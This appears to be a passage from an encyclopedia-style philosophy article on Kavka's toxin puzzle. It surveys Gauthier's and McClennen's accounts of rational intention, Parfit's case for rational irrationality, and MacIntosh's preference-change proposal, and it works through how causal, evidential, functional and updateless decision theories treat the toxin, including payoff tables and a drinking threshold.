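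A defender of separability will also object that, by the afternoon, the resolute chooser is about to give up $10,000 worth of comfort for nothing. The philosopher Fumagalli points out that people who deny that intentions like this chooser's can be rational commonly assume you must maximise what you can get from each point of choice onwards. McClennen assumes instead that what you get from the whole plan matters, so neither side's argument will persuade someone who starts from the other assumption.

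Chrisoula Andreou also thinks this is the real disagreement between Gauthier and his critics. In *Figuring Out How to Proceed with Evaluation After Figuring Out What Matters* (2016), she objects to his suggestion that we should evaluate acts only by way of the deliberation behind them. She argues that even the most direct evaluation of an intentional act involves evaluating ways of deliberating, because you can't fully describe what someone is intentionally doing without describing how she is deliberating about it. For instance, if you say someone should have put the vial down, you are already criticising the reasoning that led her to pick it up.

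Andreou suggests that it is more useful to ask whether we should evaluate both acts and deliberation on the whole or through time. If we evaluate on the whole, intending to drink and then drinking looks good because it is worth $990,000. If we evaluate through time, forming the intention looks excellent but drinking looks pointless. Gauthier mixes the two approaches, since he assesses the whole course of action but asks you to reassess it with your latest information when you come to act. This reassessment helps him with the foolish promise, but it also prevents him from recommending the gamble with the blood test.

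### From a rational plan to a rational act

Gauthier and McClennen both need a connection between the rationality of forming an intention and the rationality of carrying it out. In *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, Mele (1996) criticises this connection and the use each of them makes of it. He also critically examines the two morals that Kavka drew from the puzzle.

Gauthier says that a person's reasons for performing an act can derive from her reasons for forming the intention to perform it. Ted, the man in Mele's earlier paper who will drink the toxin whatever he does, is a useful test of this claim. It was rational for Ted to form his intention for the sake of the million, so if reasons carry over from intentions to acts, he should also have a reason to drink. Mele denies that he has one.

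Gauthier could insist that Ted does have a reason to drink, because drinking completes a course of action that made him rich. But Ted's case shows that you can explain how someone wins the money without any such reason. An ordinary person, unlike Ted, has a reason to abandon her intention to drink, so she needs a stronger reason to keep it. The million can provide one only if it still counts in favour of drinking once nothing she does can affect whether she gets it. Gauthier's account of deliberation is meant to show that it does, so Ted is a counterexample only for people who already doubt that account.

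Levy objects that Gauthier's argument fails to rule out rational irrationality. Gauthier had more or less granted this, since he says that his objector's position involves no formal inconsistency and claims only to have an alternative on which deliberation does not defeat itself. So the case for drinking depends on how much weight you give to that advantage. The advantage is real, but Gauthier's own trouble with risky assurances makes it smaller than it first looks, and his view implies that you should drink the toxin even though doing so can no longer earn you anything. Parfit (2001) makes this kind of implication look even worse with the example of a disposition that once saved your life and is now about to kill you.

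Someone willing to accept that consequence may have to go further than Gauthier does. In *The Newxin puzzle*, Andreou (2008) constructs a choice situation to test the general strategy of revising our picture of rationality to fit better with practical success. She concludes that the strategy leads to a more radical revision than the debate had suggested.

A simpler case than Andreou's shows why someone might feel pressure to go further. Suppose that the billionaire scanned your brain last week, before you had heard of the toxin, and paid a million dollars into your account if his very reliable machine predicted that you would drink it when offered it. Today he hands you the vial and explains all this. You have formed no intention and given no assurance, so nothing you could do is incompatible with your earlier acts. Gauthier's procedure then ends at its first step, and you should refuse.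 But the billionaire has paid most of the people who would drink and few of those who would refuse.

Followers of Gauthier's theory miss out on a million dollars in this case, as followers of the usual theory do in the original puzzle. If that loss counts against the usual theory, it seems to count against Gauthier's too. He could reply that a rational person is responsible only for the commitments she has made. But Kavka's defenders can similarly reply that a rational person is responsible only for what she can still affect, and Gauthier did not accept that as an excuse for losing the money in the original puzzle.

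## The view that it can be rational to make yourself irrational

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Derek Parfit agrees with Gauthier that you would benefit from becoming someone who drinks the toxin, but denies that this would make drinking it rational. He compares Gauthier's view with the Self-interest Theory, on which an act is rational if you can expect it to be best for you. On that theory, acquiring a disposition is an act like any other. Suppose a pill would turn you into a toxin drinker tonight. Taking it would be an example of rational irrationality. It would be rational to take the pill, because you would end up with $990,000 instead of nothing, but drinking the toxin tomorrow would be a separate, irrational act, because it would make you ill and gain you nothing.

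If such a pill exists, you can't act rationally both tonight and tomorrow by the theory's standard. If you don't take the pill, you can act rationally tomorrow, but you will have made a $990,000 mistake tonight. Under the theory, it is therefore rational to take the pill, even though you will then make a $10,000 mistake tomorrow.

Parfit and Gauthier would therefore give you the same advice tonight. But if the pill turned out to be weaker than advertised and you found at noon tomorrow that you could still refuse the toxin, Parfit would tell you to pour it away and Gauthier would tell you to drink it.

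### Schelling's Case

Parfit named one of his main examples after Thomas Schelling, whose 1956 paper on bargaining explained how a threat can benefit the person who makes it even if carrying it out would not. In the example, a robber threatens to start killing Parfit's children unless Parfit unlocks his safe. It would be irrational to ignore the threat. But if Parfit gives in, the robber may kill the whole family anyway, to reduce his chance of being caught. So Parfit takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber can see that threats are pointless and that Parfit is in no state to call the police, so the robber is less likely to kill anyone.

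Taking the drug was rational, but it is hard to believe that burning the manuscripts was rational too. Gauthier objected that the crazy behaviour is what convinces the robber, so it benefits Parfit and is rational on any view. Parfit therefore adds that the robber watches him take the drug and knows what it does, so the crazy acts now have only bad effects. On Gauthier's view they are still rational, because they come from a disposition worth having, as long as they don't do more harm than the disposition does good. Parfit points out that even David Hume required a rational person to be trying to achieve her aims.

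A toxin drinker is much less strange than the drugged man, because she calmly carries out a decision that made her rich, while he tries to frustrate his own aims. Gauthier could say that an act is rational only if it comes from a rational way of deliberating, which would exclude the drugged man's acts if he isn't really deliberating. But Gauthier would then have to take back his earlier concession that those acts were rational.

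### Your Fatal Threat

In Parfit's other case, you and he are alone on a desert island, and neither of you can hide your intentions from the other. You become a threat-fulfiller and try to make him your slave by regularly threatening to set off a bomb. His only way to stay free is to become a threat-ignorer, since you would then see that threatening him is useless. He manages to acquire this disposition, but in a momentary lapse you threaten to blow both of you up unless he gives you a coconut.

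Gauthier at first held a principle that Parfit calls (A), on which it is rational to act on a disposition if you acquired it because you reasonably believed that it would make your life go better. He accepted that, under (A), Parfit should keep the coconut and die. He later moved to (B), on which it is rational to act on a disposition if you now have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better. Parfit learns from the fatal threat that becoming a threat-ignorer was a mistake, so (B) no longer supports keeping the coconut.

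Parfit then changes the story. Suppose he would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, perhaps because he would have obeyed an order that proved fatal. Becoming one made his life go better, so under (B) he should refuse you the coconut and be blown up. To block the reply that death is no worse than slavery, Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so he will soon be free if he hands over the coconut.

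Gauthier has to agree that it would now be rational for Parfit to lose his disposition if he could, so it is hard to see why acting on it should still be rational. Gauthier himself says that an exception could make the disposition less valuable, which weakens the objection that Parfit should have become disposed to ignore threats except when ignoring them would be disastrous. If you were disposed to drink the toxin except when drinking would be pointless, for instance, the scanner would not detect an intention to drink.

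Even if Parfit can't overcome his disposition, that doesn't make it rational to act on it. When Gauthier gave up (A), he accepted that acting on a disposition can be irrational even though you acquired it rationally. If you have since learned that acquiring it was a terrible mistake, being unable to lose it may at most excuse what you do.

This leaves (C), on which it is rational to act on a disposition if you have reason to believe that having it is making your life go better now. Under (C), Parfit can hand over the coconut. But (C) doesn't help Gauthier much, because he wanted to show that it is rational to keep your promises. Being trustworthy helps you while you are negotiating an agreement. Once the other person has done her part, you would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break your promise, if you could do so secretly.

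Schelling's Case is also a problem for (C), because Parfit's madness is making his life go better for as long as the robber is in the house. The table shows which acts each principle makes rational, assuming that you have somehow acquired the disposition to drink the toxin:

| Act | (A) You had good reason to acquire the disposition | (B) Acquiring it made your life go better | (C) Having it is making your life go better now |
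|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the coconut in the original story | Yes | No | No |
| Refusing it after the disposition has saved your life | Yes | Yes | No |
| Burning the manuscripts while the robber is there | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drinking the toxin in the afternoon | Yes | Yes | No |

Under (C) you should refuse the toxin, because by the afternoon you have already earned the million by having the disposition, and acting on it can only make you ill. So Gauthier needs (A) or (B) to defend drinking, and both imply that Parfit should sometimes die for a coconut. Gauthier's 1994 test seems to imply this too, since it compares keeping a commitment with never having made it, and Parfit would already be dead if he hadn't made his.

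### Kagan's objection

Gauthier's complaint about the Self-interest Theory is that it is what Parfit calls indirectly self-defeating. As Darwall (2022) explains, this means that if you try to achieve the aims the theory gives you, you will on the whole achieve them less well. Gauthier infers that agents should accept his theory instead, and Darwall stresses how much he takes this to show. He concludes that his theory is correct, as well as that it would be rational to make yourself believe it. In Parfit's reconstruction, the argument originally went like this:

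1. An act is rational if you can expect it to be best for you (the Self-interest Theory).
2. It would be better for you to believe Gauthier's theory than the Self-interest Theory.
3. So it is rational to make yourself believe Gauthier's theory.
4. So Gauthier's theory is true.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected to this argument in a letter to Parfit. The two theories are incompatible, so if the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false. If the Self-interest Theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies you should believe. Either way, the fact that it implies you should believe Gauthier's theory is no evidence that Gauthier's theory is true.

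Gauthier later dropped the first step and argued for his theory directly. Parfit replies that Gauthier still needs to show how the benefits of a belief about rationality could establish its truth. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality, and agreed that the beliefs would still be false. Even without a demon, one person might benefit from a belief about rationality and another from its opposite, and the two beliefs can't both be true.

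Gauthier says that the objector he answers in *Assure and Threaten* might be Parfit. This objector thinks you should convince yourself, falsely, that you have sufficient reason to drink. Gauthier points out that ordinary advice to follow a rule of thumb instead of working everything out protects you from mistakes in reasoning, whereas the objector wants to protect you from the results of reasoning correctly. This is why Gauthier complains that the objector's rational person has to get around her own reasoning, when on Gauthier's account she could simply decide to drink.

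Kagan's objection defeats the argument that starts from the Self-interest Theory. It does not directly affect this reply, which relies on a claim about what a theory of practical reason should do for the people who follow it. But Parfit rejects that claim too. If someone rewards irrationality, you will do worse by being rational, and he thinks any good theory should allow for this. Gauthier accepts this for beliefs, since he agrees that no theory could stop a demon from rewarding bad reasoning about the facts. Parfit answers that a theory could easily do so by calling any reasoning rational if it benefits you, though nobody would think this improved the theory.

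Gauthier can say that the two cases differ, because beliefs are judged by whether they are true and he sees no similar standard for single acts. Levy argues that Gauthier's own method supplies one. Gauthier judges the whole course of action by its outcome, so he should judge the act of drinking the same way, and drinking the toxin has a worse outcome than pouring it away. To avoid this conclusion, Gauthier would have to explain why the rationality of the course depends on its outcome while the rationality of the act depends on the course.

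Gauthier answers that your way of deliberating affects more of your life than any single act. But Parfit agrees that you should care about how you deliberate, and would tell you to change it if you could. If, on Parfit's view, you would have to pay for pills and hypnotists to make that change, you have a reason to wish that Gauthier were right, but that is not the same as a reason to think he is.

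### Precommitment, drugs and false beliefs

If Parfit is right, you should try to make yourself a drinker before midnight. The four main means differ in what they change:

| Means | What changes | Would drinking then be irrational? | Is it against the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitment | The consequences of refusing | No | Yes |
| Hypnosis or a drug | Your dispositions, without giving you a reason | Yes | Yes for hypnosis, and presumably for a drug with the same effect |
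| A false belief about reasons | What you think you have reason to do | Yes | Only if you get it by a forbidden method |
| New preferences | What you want | On the Self-interest Theory, yes; on a theory based on preferences, no | Only if you get them by a forbidden method |

Precommitment gives you a real reason to drink, so it involves no irrationality. Gauthier dismisses this kind of solution as a dodge because it is usually more burdensome than just making up your mind and doesn't explain why good reasoning should leave you worse off.

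Some arrangements for getting yourself to drink the toxin would not give you an intention to drink it. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, distinguishes what you can intend from what you can only arrange. If a million dollars depended on your drinking the toxin right now, you could easily intend to drink it. You could also decide tonight to switch on a machine that would pour it down your throat tomorrow, if the payment depended on that. But you would then swallow the toxin because the machine forced you to, and the scanner tests for an intention to drink.

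You could set the machine to start at one o'clock unless you had already drunk the toxin. You would then be much like Mele's Ted, who will drink whatever happens, so you might as well intend to drink it yourself at noon and collect the million. This plan would work by removing your reason to refuse, so the billionaire's lawyers would surely object to it as a forbidden outside incentive.

A drug that makes you irrational has to do more in the toxin puzzle than it did for Parfit in Schelling's Case. He only had to stop responding to threats, so almost any kind of madness would do. Someone who needs to give a sincere assurance has to become irrational "in just the right way", as Gauthier puts it. A person who had simply lost her mind might or might not drink the toxin, but to win the million she would need to intend at midnight to drink it.

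On the Self-interest Theory, the ideal drug would also wear off by morning, so that you could keep the money and refuse the toxin. But if you knew at midnight that it would wear off, you would expect to refuse, and you would be no closer to winning the money. The drug would therefore have to make you forget that it wears off. That is one of the main facts of the situation, and the contract also forbids forgetting those.

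If reading Gauthier that evening persuaded you by midnight that drinking would be rational, you could form the intention without hypnosis, and you would win the million even if he was wrong. The contract doesn't forbid this. Parfit raises the same possibility about deterrence. Gauthier claims that people could not intend to retaliate if they thought retaliation would be irrational, and Parfit replies that perhaps they could easily form the intention if they first came to believe Gauthier's theory.

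As Parfit notes, however, it isn't easy to acquire a belief when your only ground for it is that having it would benefit you. The money would make you want to agree with Gauthier's essay, but it wouldn't help you judge whether his arguments were good. You would face the same difficulty if you were offered a million dollars to believe that grass is blue, though it is less severe here because there are serious arguments for Gauthier's theory. Someone who was already undecided about the theory might succeed, but it would be harder for a reader who found Kagan's objection convincing.

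### Changing what you want

Duncan MacIntosh thinks you should change your preferences instead of your beliefs about reasons. He reaches this proposal through a problem for Gauthier that builds on Mark Vorobej's argument about deterrence. Gauthier tells you to have whatever disposition will make your life go best. Before midnight, that is a disposition to drink the toxin, but after ten in the morning, when the money has arrived, it is a disposition to refuse. So by Gauthier's standard you should change back before the afternoon, and since you can foresee this at midnight, you can't expect to drink. MacIntosh (2013) calls this the reversion problem in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*.

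He thinks it arises because Gauthier leaves your desires as they were. You still want to avoid the illness, and you keep assessing your dispositions by that desire. If your desires changed as well, you would have no reason to change back. MacIntosh develops the proposal for deterrence and cooperation, but it extends naturally to the toxin:

1. Tonight you want the money and don't want to be ill.
2. You can best satisfy these desires by coming to want, above all, to drink the toxin tomorrow.
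3. So it is rational to replace your present desires with ones that include this.
4. Tomorrow, drinking will best satisfy the desires you then have, so it will be rational.
5. At midnight you can foresee this, so you can rationally intend to drink.

On this account, you act on your strongest desires at every stage. If someone offered you a free pill at noon that would restore your old desires, you would turn it down, because it would stop you from drinking the toxin.

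Kavka and the philosopher David Lewis had considered a similar proposal for deterrence and rejected it. They argued that a new preference might conflict with your other preferences, and that acting on it could still be irrational given all of them. Suppose you acquired a taste for finishing what you had started, and would pay $5,000 to indulge it. You would still rather pour the toxin away, because avoiding the illness is worth $10,000 to you. MacIntosh replies that you must revise your whole set of preferences so that you prefer drinking to everything else in this situation. A new desire worth $15,000 would be enough, because by your new standards drinking would leave you $5,000 better off than refusing.

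MacIntosh thinks it can be rational to pursue what you want by ceasing to want it, odd as that may seem. In his Gift Dilemma, someone will give you a thing you badly want only if you come to want very badly not to have it. His reason for allowing the change is that a desire can be satisfied after you have stopped having it. People make wills, for example, although they won't be there to enjoy the result. The toxin is an easier case, because you can go on wanting the million.

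If the drinker acquires a desire to drink the toxin, as MacIntosh proposes, whether she acts irrationally depends on which theory of rationality is correct. *Is the Self-Interest Theory Self-Defeating?* (2010) quotes Parfit's statement of the Self-interest Theory, which includes the claim that it is irrational to do what you believe will be worse for you. Wanting to drink the toxin does not make a day of painful illness any better for you, so on this theory the drinker still acts irrationally. If rationality instead means satisfying the desires you have when you act, she acts rationally and has not made herself irrational. Parfit sets this difference aside by supposing that what people prefer coincides with what is good for them, but a drinker who changes her preferences for money comes to prefer something that is worse for her.

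MacIntosh argues that we can't simply accept Parfit's view that it can be rational to make yourself irrational. Suppose a theory requires you to do whatever advances your desires, but forbids you to intend acts that go against them. The theory requires you to go to a hypnotist tonight, because that would advance your desires, but also forbids you to go, because the hypnotist would give you a forbidden intention. MacIntosh concludes that such theories are contradictory, and that only a change of desires avoids the contradiction.

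Parfit can reply that the second half of the argument doesn't follow. The Self-interest Theory implies that drinking tomorrow will be irrational, but not that it is irrational to do something tonight that will cause you to act irrationally tomorrow. There would be a contradiction only if making yourself irrational were always irrational, which Parfit denies.

A more pressing question for MacIntosh is how you would acquire the new desires. He agrees that people could use a hypnotist or a pill, but argues that a fully rational person would not need to. When you want to catch a train and see that you have to leave now, you come to want to leave without any special technique. He thinks a rational person's desires would likewise change automatically once she saw that the change would serve her existing desires.

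The comparison is weaker than it looks. Leaving now helps you catch the train, so your desire to make the journey carries over to leaving. In the toxin case, *wanting* to drink helps you get the million but drinking doesn't, so the money is a state-given reason for the desire, as it was for the intention. On the Humean theory MacIntosh uses, nothing about the toxin itself could make it a mistake to want to drink it. That may show that the new desire would not be irrational, but it doesn't show that seeing the desire's usefulness would be enough to produce it.

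MacIntosh answers that if reason requires the change, a rational person will undergo it, and that someone who doesn't is to that extent irrational. But if this answer were enough, it seems Kavka's opponents could say the same about the intention to drink, and there would be no need to change your desires first. Levy thinks the intention would be rational but warns that it doesn't follow that you could form it.

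You also have only until midnight. People learn to like things they used to avoid, and someone with a year to prepare might come to take pride in carrying out whatever she had decided to do. Kavka stipulates that you don't already have such pride, and a few hours may not be long enough to acquire it without hypnosis. In Mele's version, you would not be paid even if you succeeded, because the billionaire pays only if you are convinced at midnight that you will have no reason to drink the toxin. A new desire to drink it would give you a reason, and if Gauthier's argument had persuaded you, you would think you had one.

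Under Kavka's terms, the person best placed to win is someone Gauthier had already convinced before she heard of the billionaire's offer. She can simply decide to drink, without first having to change how she thinks. Parfit would say that her mistake is a lucky one, because it earns her a million dollars in the morning, even though it also makes her ill that afternoon.

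## What updateless and functional decision theories say about the toxin

Someone who follows Gauthier can win the money in Kavka's puzzle, but not if the billionaire pays based on a brain scan taken last week, before she had committed to anything. Some decision theorists think a single rule covers both cases. They think you should choose as though you were determining the output of your decision procedure, both when you act and when someone accurately predicts you.

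### Four theories

In causal decision theory, you choose the act that will have the best effects. In evidential decision theory, you choose the act that you would be most pleased to learn you had performed. The two disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which one box holds $1,000 and another holds $1 million only if a predictor expected you to leave the $1,000. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, since the choice can't affect a prediction that has already been made. An evidential decision theorist leaves the $1,000, because leaving it is good evidence that the other box is full.

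*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed that you should treat your choice as the output of a fixed decision procedure and ask which output would be best. In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, you choose a policy, which specifies in advance what you do in each situation you may meet, and then follow it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes functional decision theory as a generalisation of Dai's theory.

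Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) note in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that functional and evidential decision theory agree about Newcomb's problem. The two theories disagree, however, about the toxin.

### With the money in the bank

By the afternoon, a causal decision theorist compares $990,000 for drinking with $1,000,000 for refusing, so she refuses. An evidential decision theorist makes the same comparison, because she already knows she has the money, and drinking would be evidence only that she was about to be ill. Both can foresee this at midnight, so neither can form the intention to drink, and both get $0.

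The evidential decision theorist couldn't solve the toxin puzzle by not looking at her bank balance. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would pay for a blindfold if both of Newcomb's boxes were transparent, since not knowing what was in them would let her treat leaving the $1,000 as good news. With the toxin, she would remember whether, at midnight, she had intended to drink, and she trusts the scanner, so she would know her balance anyway. To avoid knowing it, she would have to forget her own intention, which the contract forbids.

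Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss the toxin puzzle, although they list Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* among earlier works with similar ideas. We have to infer their verdict from the cases they do discuss, and the closest is Parfit's hitchhiker. You are dying in the desert, and a driver will take you to the city only if you will pay her $1,000 when you get there. She can't make you pay, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Causal and evidential decision theorists agree that once you are in the city, you have nothing to gain by paying. If you reason as they do, you can't honestly tell the driver that you will pay, and she leaves you in the desert.

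A functional decision theorist pays. She thinks the driver's judgement depends on what her decision procedure produces when she reaches the city, because both she and the driver can work that out in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It holds between a decision procedure's output and anything that depends on that output, such as an accurate prediction of it. They compare it to the relation between two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither affects the other, but you can't sensibly imagine one giving a different answer to a sum while the other's answer stays the same.

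In functional decision theory, a mere correlation between an act and an outcome is not a reason for or against the act. Suppose a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Smokers would get cancer more often, but the lesion doesn't depend on what anyone decides about smoking. A functional decision theorist who enjoys smoking would therefore smoke.

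### The threshold for drinking

If your midnight intention depends on what you will decide in the afternoon, you should compare being someone who drinks with being someone who refuses. Let *p* be the probability that the scan matches what you will do, *M* the prize and *T* the harm from the illness.

1. If you are going to drink, you get the prize with probability *p* and are ill either way, so drinking is worth *pM* − *T*.
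2. If you are going to refuse, you get the prize only if the scan is wrong, so refusing is worth (1 − *p*)*M*.
3. Drinking is therefore better if *pM* − *T* > (1 − *p*)*M*, which simplifies to (2*p* − 1)*M* > *T*.
4. Solving for *p* gives *p* > ½ + *T*/(2*M*).

With a prize of $1,000,000 and an illness that costs $10,000, *p* must be greater than 0.505:

| Chance that the scan matches your act | Value of drinking | Value of refusing |
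|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | $490,000 | $500,000 |
| 50.5% | $495,000 | $495,000 |
| 75% | $740,000 | $250,000 |
| 99% | $980,000 | $10,000 |
| 100% | $990,000 | $0 |

So drinking is the better policy even if the scan is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss.

Wapner reaches almost the same formula with the model that he concluded was useless to a rational player. In his version, a lie detector tests what you say about your intention. Its sensitivity is the chance that it catches a lie, and its specificity is the chance that it recognises the truth. You can intend to drink or not, and you can tell the truth about it or lie. He gives an example in which the prize is $1,000,000, the illness costs $100,000, the sensitivity is 80% and the specificity is 90%:

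| | You tell the truth | You lie |
|---|---:|---:|
| You intend to drink | $800,000 | $700,000 |
| You do not intend to drink | $100,000 | $200,000 |

In general, intending to drink is the better choice if the sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1 + *T*/*M*. When they are equal, this is the same threshold as before. Wapner puts both at 70% to 80% for existing lie detectors, which is easily enough. His model also implies, oddly, that if the machine is better at catching lies than at recognising the truth, you should intend to drink and deny it.

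Wapner subtracts the cost of the illness whenever you intend to drink, so he assumes that anyone who intends to drink will do so. But he thinks a rational person can't act on the model's result, and suggests that someone who irrationally believed in backward causation would have a better chance of winning. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that drinking can't change the bank balance, but they deny that their agent needs any such belief. She thinks what she could intend at midnight depended on how her reasoning would turn out in the afternoon, without any signal traveling back in time.

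Wapner also borrows a comparison with golf. A golfer's follow-through can't affect a ball that has already left the club, but if she knew she couldn't follow through, she couldn't line up the shot properly. This explains why you can't intend to drink while knowing that you won't. The comparison is less useful for deciding whether to drink once you have the vial in your hand, because a golfer usually has nothing to gain by stopping halfway through her swing. If following through hurt her back, and she could stop safely once the ball had gone, she would have a good reason to do so.

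### What the scanner reads

The threshold depends on how often the scan matches what people later do, but Kavka's machine detects only their present intention. It could detect intentions perfectly even in his variant where past winners drank less often than past losers, because the winners might have sincerely intended to drink and then changed their minds.

To connect the scan with the act, we need two probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that the scanner reads your intention correctly, and *s* the chance that your intention matches what you later do. The scan matches your act if both are right or both are wrong. If the errors are independent, then:

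*p* = *qs* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)

It follows that 2*p* − 1 = (2*q* − 1)(2*s* − 1), so drinking is the better policy if (2*q* − 1)(2*s* − 1)*M* > *T*.

Kavka stipulates that the scanner is accurate, which sets *q* to 1 but leaves *s* open. If your intentions predict your acts no better than a coin toss, you should refuse the toxin however accurate the scanner is. If your intentions match your acts 90% of the time, *p* is 70% even when the scanner is right only 75% of the time. Drinking is then worth $690,000 and refusing $300,000.

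For a functional decision theorist, it also matters why your intentions match your acts. Suppose that at midnight you run through the reasoning you will go through in the afternoon. You can intend to drink if that reasoning ends in drinking, but not if it ends in refusal, because then you expect to refuse. The scan therefore depends on the outcome of your afternoon's reasoning, since the scanner reads an intention based on your own prediction of that outcome. The driver in the desert likewise detects only whether you are sincere. In this case a functional decision theorist drinks, and because she can predict this at midnight, she can form the intention and win the money.

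But suppose the match comes from temperament. Stubborn people might find it easier to talk themselves into the intention at midnight and harder to give it up the next day. Drinking would then be a sign of the temperament that won you the money, much as smoking is a sign of the lesion. Your intention at midnight would have been the same whatever you went on to conclude that afternoon, so a functional decision theorist should pour the toxin away.

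A person can also intend to drink and then not drink because she changes her mind. A myopic chooser doesn't foresee this change, so she can sincerely intend to drink, and she therefore has no reason to drink when the time comes. Someone who foresees the change can't separate intending from drinking this way.

Functional decision theory therefore disagrees with Gauthier's theory in two kinds of case. Suppose you were myopic last night, won the million and became a functional decision theorist this morning. Gauthier would tell you to drink, because you made a sincere commitment that has left you better off. By your new theory you should refuse, because last night's intention didn't depend on this afternoon's reasoning. If the billionaire instead paid you on the basis of last week's scan, Gauthier would let you refuse, but by your new theory you should drink.

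These verdicts assume that you can tell what depends on what. Soares and Fallenstein say in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) that no satisfactory theory of such "what if" reasoning exists yet. Yudkowsky and Soares describe working out subjunctive dependencies from observation as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and their formula takes a map of the dependencies as given. In the toxin puzzle, most of the difficulty is in working out whether your midnight intention depended on your present reasoning, because the arithmetic is easy once you know that.

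### Choosing a whole policy

You will know your bank balance when you decide whether to drink. The formula that Yudkowsky and Soares use selects an act for the particular observation you have made, such as finding a million dollars in your account. They say in footnotes that they prefer a version that selects a policy, which specifies an act for every observation you might make, but they think the difference matters only in certain dilemmas involving several agents.

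It can matter for the toxin if the billionaire is strict. Suppose he pays only if you are settled on drinking whether or not the money arrives, and that he has a perfect scanner and you have perfect foresight. You then have four policies:

| Policy | Does he pay? | Value |
|---|---|---:|
| Drink whatever your balance is | Yes | $990,000 |
| Drink only if he has paid | No | $0 |
| Drink only if he has not paid | No | −$10,000 |
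| Never drink | No | $0 |

If you compare whole policies, you will choose to drink whatever your balance is. But you could miss this if you consider one balance at a time. If you assume you would refuse after being paid, then drinking after not being paid would only make you ill. And if you assume you would refuse after not being paid, it doesn't matter what you would do after being paid, because you never will be. So you could settle on never drinking, even though always drinking is the better policy, worth $990,000. Explicitly choosing a policy solves this problem of coordinating your responses to the two possible situations.

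A more lenient billionaire might accept a conditional intention to drink if the money has arrived. You could then plan to drink only if he had paid, and you would have no reason to drink if he hadn't. A similar disagreement arises over *Coherent Care*, an essay defending updateless decision theory. It describes an agent who sees that the large box in Newcomb's problem is empty and still leaves the small one, because people who would do that find the large box full. A commenter objects that the prediction depends only on what you would do if you saw a full box, so you should take the small box if the large one is empty. Both can be right about different predictors, and in the toxin puzzle you would likewise need to know exactly which intention the scanner looks for.

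*Coherent Care* also concedes that updateless decision theory needs a prior, a set of probabilities from before your observations. Suppose a second billionaire takes a million dollars from anyone he predicts would drink the first one's toxin. If you choose your policy before you know which billionaire you will meet, and think each is equally likely, drinking is worth ½ × $990,000 − ½ × $1,000,000 = −$5,000. You should then adopt a policy of refusing and keep to it even after you learn you have met the first billionaire. If you choose your policy after learning that, you should drink. Updateless decision theory doesn't specify how early the prior should be.

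### Binding yourself

Causal decision theorists have another explanation for why they miss out on the million. They would gladly have bound themselves before midnight to drink the toxin, but the contract didn't let them. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, examines a defence of this kind, which he finds in the work of Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Under this defence, which he calls the Binding Principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for people who can't bind themselves.

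In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. She will be expelled from Eden if she accepts infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and is expelled. If she could bind herself to stop after the first hundred, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden. According to the Binding Principle, her expulsion shows only that binding herself would have been useful.

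The same defence seems to cover the toxin. You hear of the offer before the midnight scan, so there would be time to bind yourself by lying down on Gauthier's couch, and a causal decision theorist would do so if the rules allowed. The defence doesn't cover every version of Newcomb's problem. Meacham points out that if the prediction was made before a causal decision theorist was born, she can't bind herself in time to influence it, so she still gets only $1,000.

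Meacham distinguishes this kind of binding, which gives you an extra option, from having the willpower to carry out any plan you make. He argues that willpower doesn't help someone who always follows standard decision theory. She would carry out a plan that agrees with the theory even without willpower, and carrying out any other plan would violate the theory. So a causal decision theorist can't win the million, however much willpower she has. McClennen's resolute chooser can win it, but only because she has given up part of the standard theory.

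Meacham also discusses whether a decision theory is self-recommending, which means roughly that acting as its followers do is among the best strategies by the theory's own standard. Causal decision theory fails this test in the toxin case at eleven in the evening. Becoming someone who will drink would cause the scanner to detect the intention, so by causal standards that is better than continuing to follow causal decision theory. If the Binding Principle were true, this failure would not count against the theory, because someone who could use the couch would have no need to change her theory. But Meacham thinks we should reject the principle, and without it the failure is at least an initial reason to look for a better theory.

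Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees that you should commit yourself to leaving the $1,000 if you can do so before the prediction. But he says that this would turn your future self into an automaton that carries out your plan without making a decision. If he is right, we can't infer from the benefits of binding yourself what you should decide when you are still free to choose. Gauthier's critic made the same point about the couch.

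### Whether a good policy makes the act rational

Drinking might be irrational even if the threshold is correct. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* objects that decision theories are about which decisions are sensible, and that which dispositions are worth having is a separate question. Parfit's argument about dispositions worth acquiring supports the same distinction. One reply is that the critic is trying to win by definition. The objection does need more than a rule about what to call a decision theory, but decisions and dispositions can be assessed separately whatever we call the theories that assess them.

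*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes to treat functional decision theory as a theory of commitment, so that it no longer competes with causal and evidential decision theory. But you can't win the prize by using functional decision theory at midnight and causal decision theory the next afternoon. If you knew at midnight that you would switch, you would expect to refuse the toxin and couldn't form the intention to drink it. To win, you have to let the commitment theory also decide whether you drink, and the critic denies that this would be rational.

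*Coherent Care* rejects the idea that the theories just ask different questions. It argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other. On this view, advice is flawed if it has you wish at midnight to be someone who will drink the toxin and then refuse it in the afternoon. This is a good reason to care about policies, but I don't think it settles the case. Once the million is in the bank, refusing serves the shared purpose well, since you want to be both rich and healthy. The conflict appears only if you think of refusing as something that would have left you with $0.

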